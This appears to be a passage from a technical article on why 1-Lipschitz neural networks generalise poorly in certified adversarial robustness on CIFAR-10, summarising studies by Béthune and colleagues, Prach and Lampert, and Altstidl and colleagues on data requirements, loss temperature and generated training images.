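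This theorem gives no rate, but we can estimate one geometrically. To know a 1-Lipschitz function to within r everywhere, we need an example within about r of every possible input. In d dimensions this takes on the order of (1/r)^d examples, so with n examples the uncertainty shrinks like n^(−1/d). A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, and 50,000^(−1/3072) is about 0.996, so 50,000 examples reduce the uncertainty by less than half a percent compared with a single example. Halving it would take 2^3072 times as many examples, a number with 925 digits.

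Béthune and colleagues also bound the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. They count a two-class prediction only if the score is at least m from zero. Their bound does not depend on the size of the network, and they conclude that networks can be arbitrarily large without a risk of overfitting if m is chosen well. But the bound grows exponentially with the input dimension d. 1-Lipschitz functions can label a set of inputs in every possible way if the inputs are at least 2m apart. For m = 36/255, the space of CIFAR-sized images can hold more than 10^5,000 such inputs.

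Their own experiment with random labels shows that this freedom matters in practice. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons fitted 99.8% of random labels for the CIFAR-100 training images and certified 91% at radius 36/255. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, which is chance level. Any valid bound that uses only the Lipschitz constant, margins of this size and the number of examples must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points. A useful bound has to include other information, such as the structure of the images and their labels.

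Real images have structure, and Prach and Lampert estimate from nearest-neighbour distances that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions. The factor n^(−1/28) is about 0.68 at 50,000 examples, much lower than 0.996. But doubling the data still brings the nearest neighbour only 2.4% closer, and Prach and Lampert calculate that a typical distance near 1 would require at least 10³¹ images.

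### A small gap can mean a poor fit

Béthune and colleagues measured how the gap between training and validation accuracy depends on the loss. They trained a small convolutional 1-Lipschitz network on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images, without data augmentation. They multiplied the scores by a number τ before the softmax, so a large τ corresponds to a low temperature in the loss described earlier. With a small τ, the gap was small, but both accuracies levelled off at a low value. With a large τ, the network fitted the training images better but needed more of them to close the gap.

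The table shows some of their results on validation images, in percent.

| τ | Training images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| 8 | 50,000 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 38.5 | 31.3 | 25.2 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 26.8 |
| 0.25 | 50,000 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 |

With τ = 8, using all the images raised clean accuracy by 25 points but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radius by about 6. A likely explanation is that small margins are enough for a low loss when τ is large, so training on the extra images produces a finer boundary rather than a wider margin.

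### Certified accuracy needs more data

Prach and Lampert prove that the two kinds can differ as much as possible. In their construction, all but one of the input values are 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last value is tiny, and its sign gives the label. A linear classifier that uses the last value is always right, but a small perturbation can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. With 23 input values, there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and any learner can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

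CIFAR-10 resembles a milder form of this construction. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Removing the first 512 components leaves 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached 85% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network certified about 9%. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, and a 1-Lipschitz network trained on them certified 64% of the training images but only 31% of the test images. Much of the information that generalises well therefore lies in directions that a small perturbation can overwrite.

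Doubling the CIFAR-10 training set while holding the total amount of training constant added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Longer training on the same images helped much less. If each further doubling added the same amount, going from 62% to 90% would take between five and six doublings, or about 2.4 million images. It would probably take more, because the gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

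These results also changed the explanation of what limits 1-Lipschitz networks. In 2023, the same two researchers had written in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that fitting the training data generally seemed harder than generalising. In later experiments, they turned off data augmentation and trained for 3,000 passes over the data. A dense AOL network then certified almost every training image even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. So capacity did not limit the network with 50,000 training images, though it could with far more data.

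Using 1-Lipschitz layers does not prevent ordinary generalisation either. Prach and Lampert found that the same architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy but no certified accuracy with one choice of loss, and 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. No setting they tried did well on both.

### Generated images

Since real CIFAR-10 images are limited, several groups have added artificial ones. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, used images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Generated images made up 70% of each pass through the data. The largest LOT network's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 64.4% to 69.1%, and its clean accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. On CIFAR-100, its certified accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.6%.

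They found that the generalisation gap of the original network was a good predictor of how much the generated images would help. This fits the view that these networks are limited more by data than by capacity. Generating more than a million images made little difference, since the same LOT network reached about 69% with 1, 5 or 10 million. Training time mattered more. Increasing the number of passes from 200 to 600 raised the best gain from 3.1 to 4.7 points, while the network trained without generated images did not improve.

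Prach and Lampert also found that the gains from generated data eventually diminish if the network stays the same size. They compared their results with a more carefully designed 1-Lipschitz network that reached 78.1% certified accuracy with a million generated images. Its designers filtered those images with a model trained on 940 million other images, so part of that gain may come from information outside CIFAR-10.
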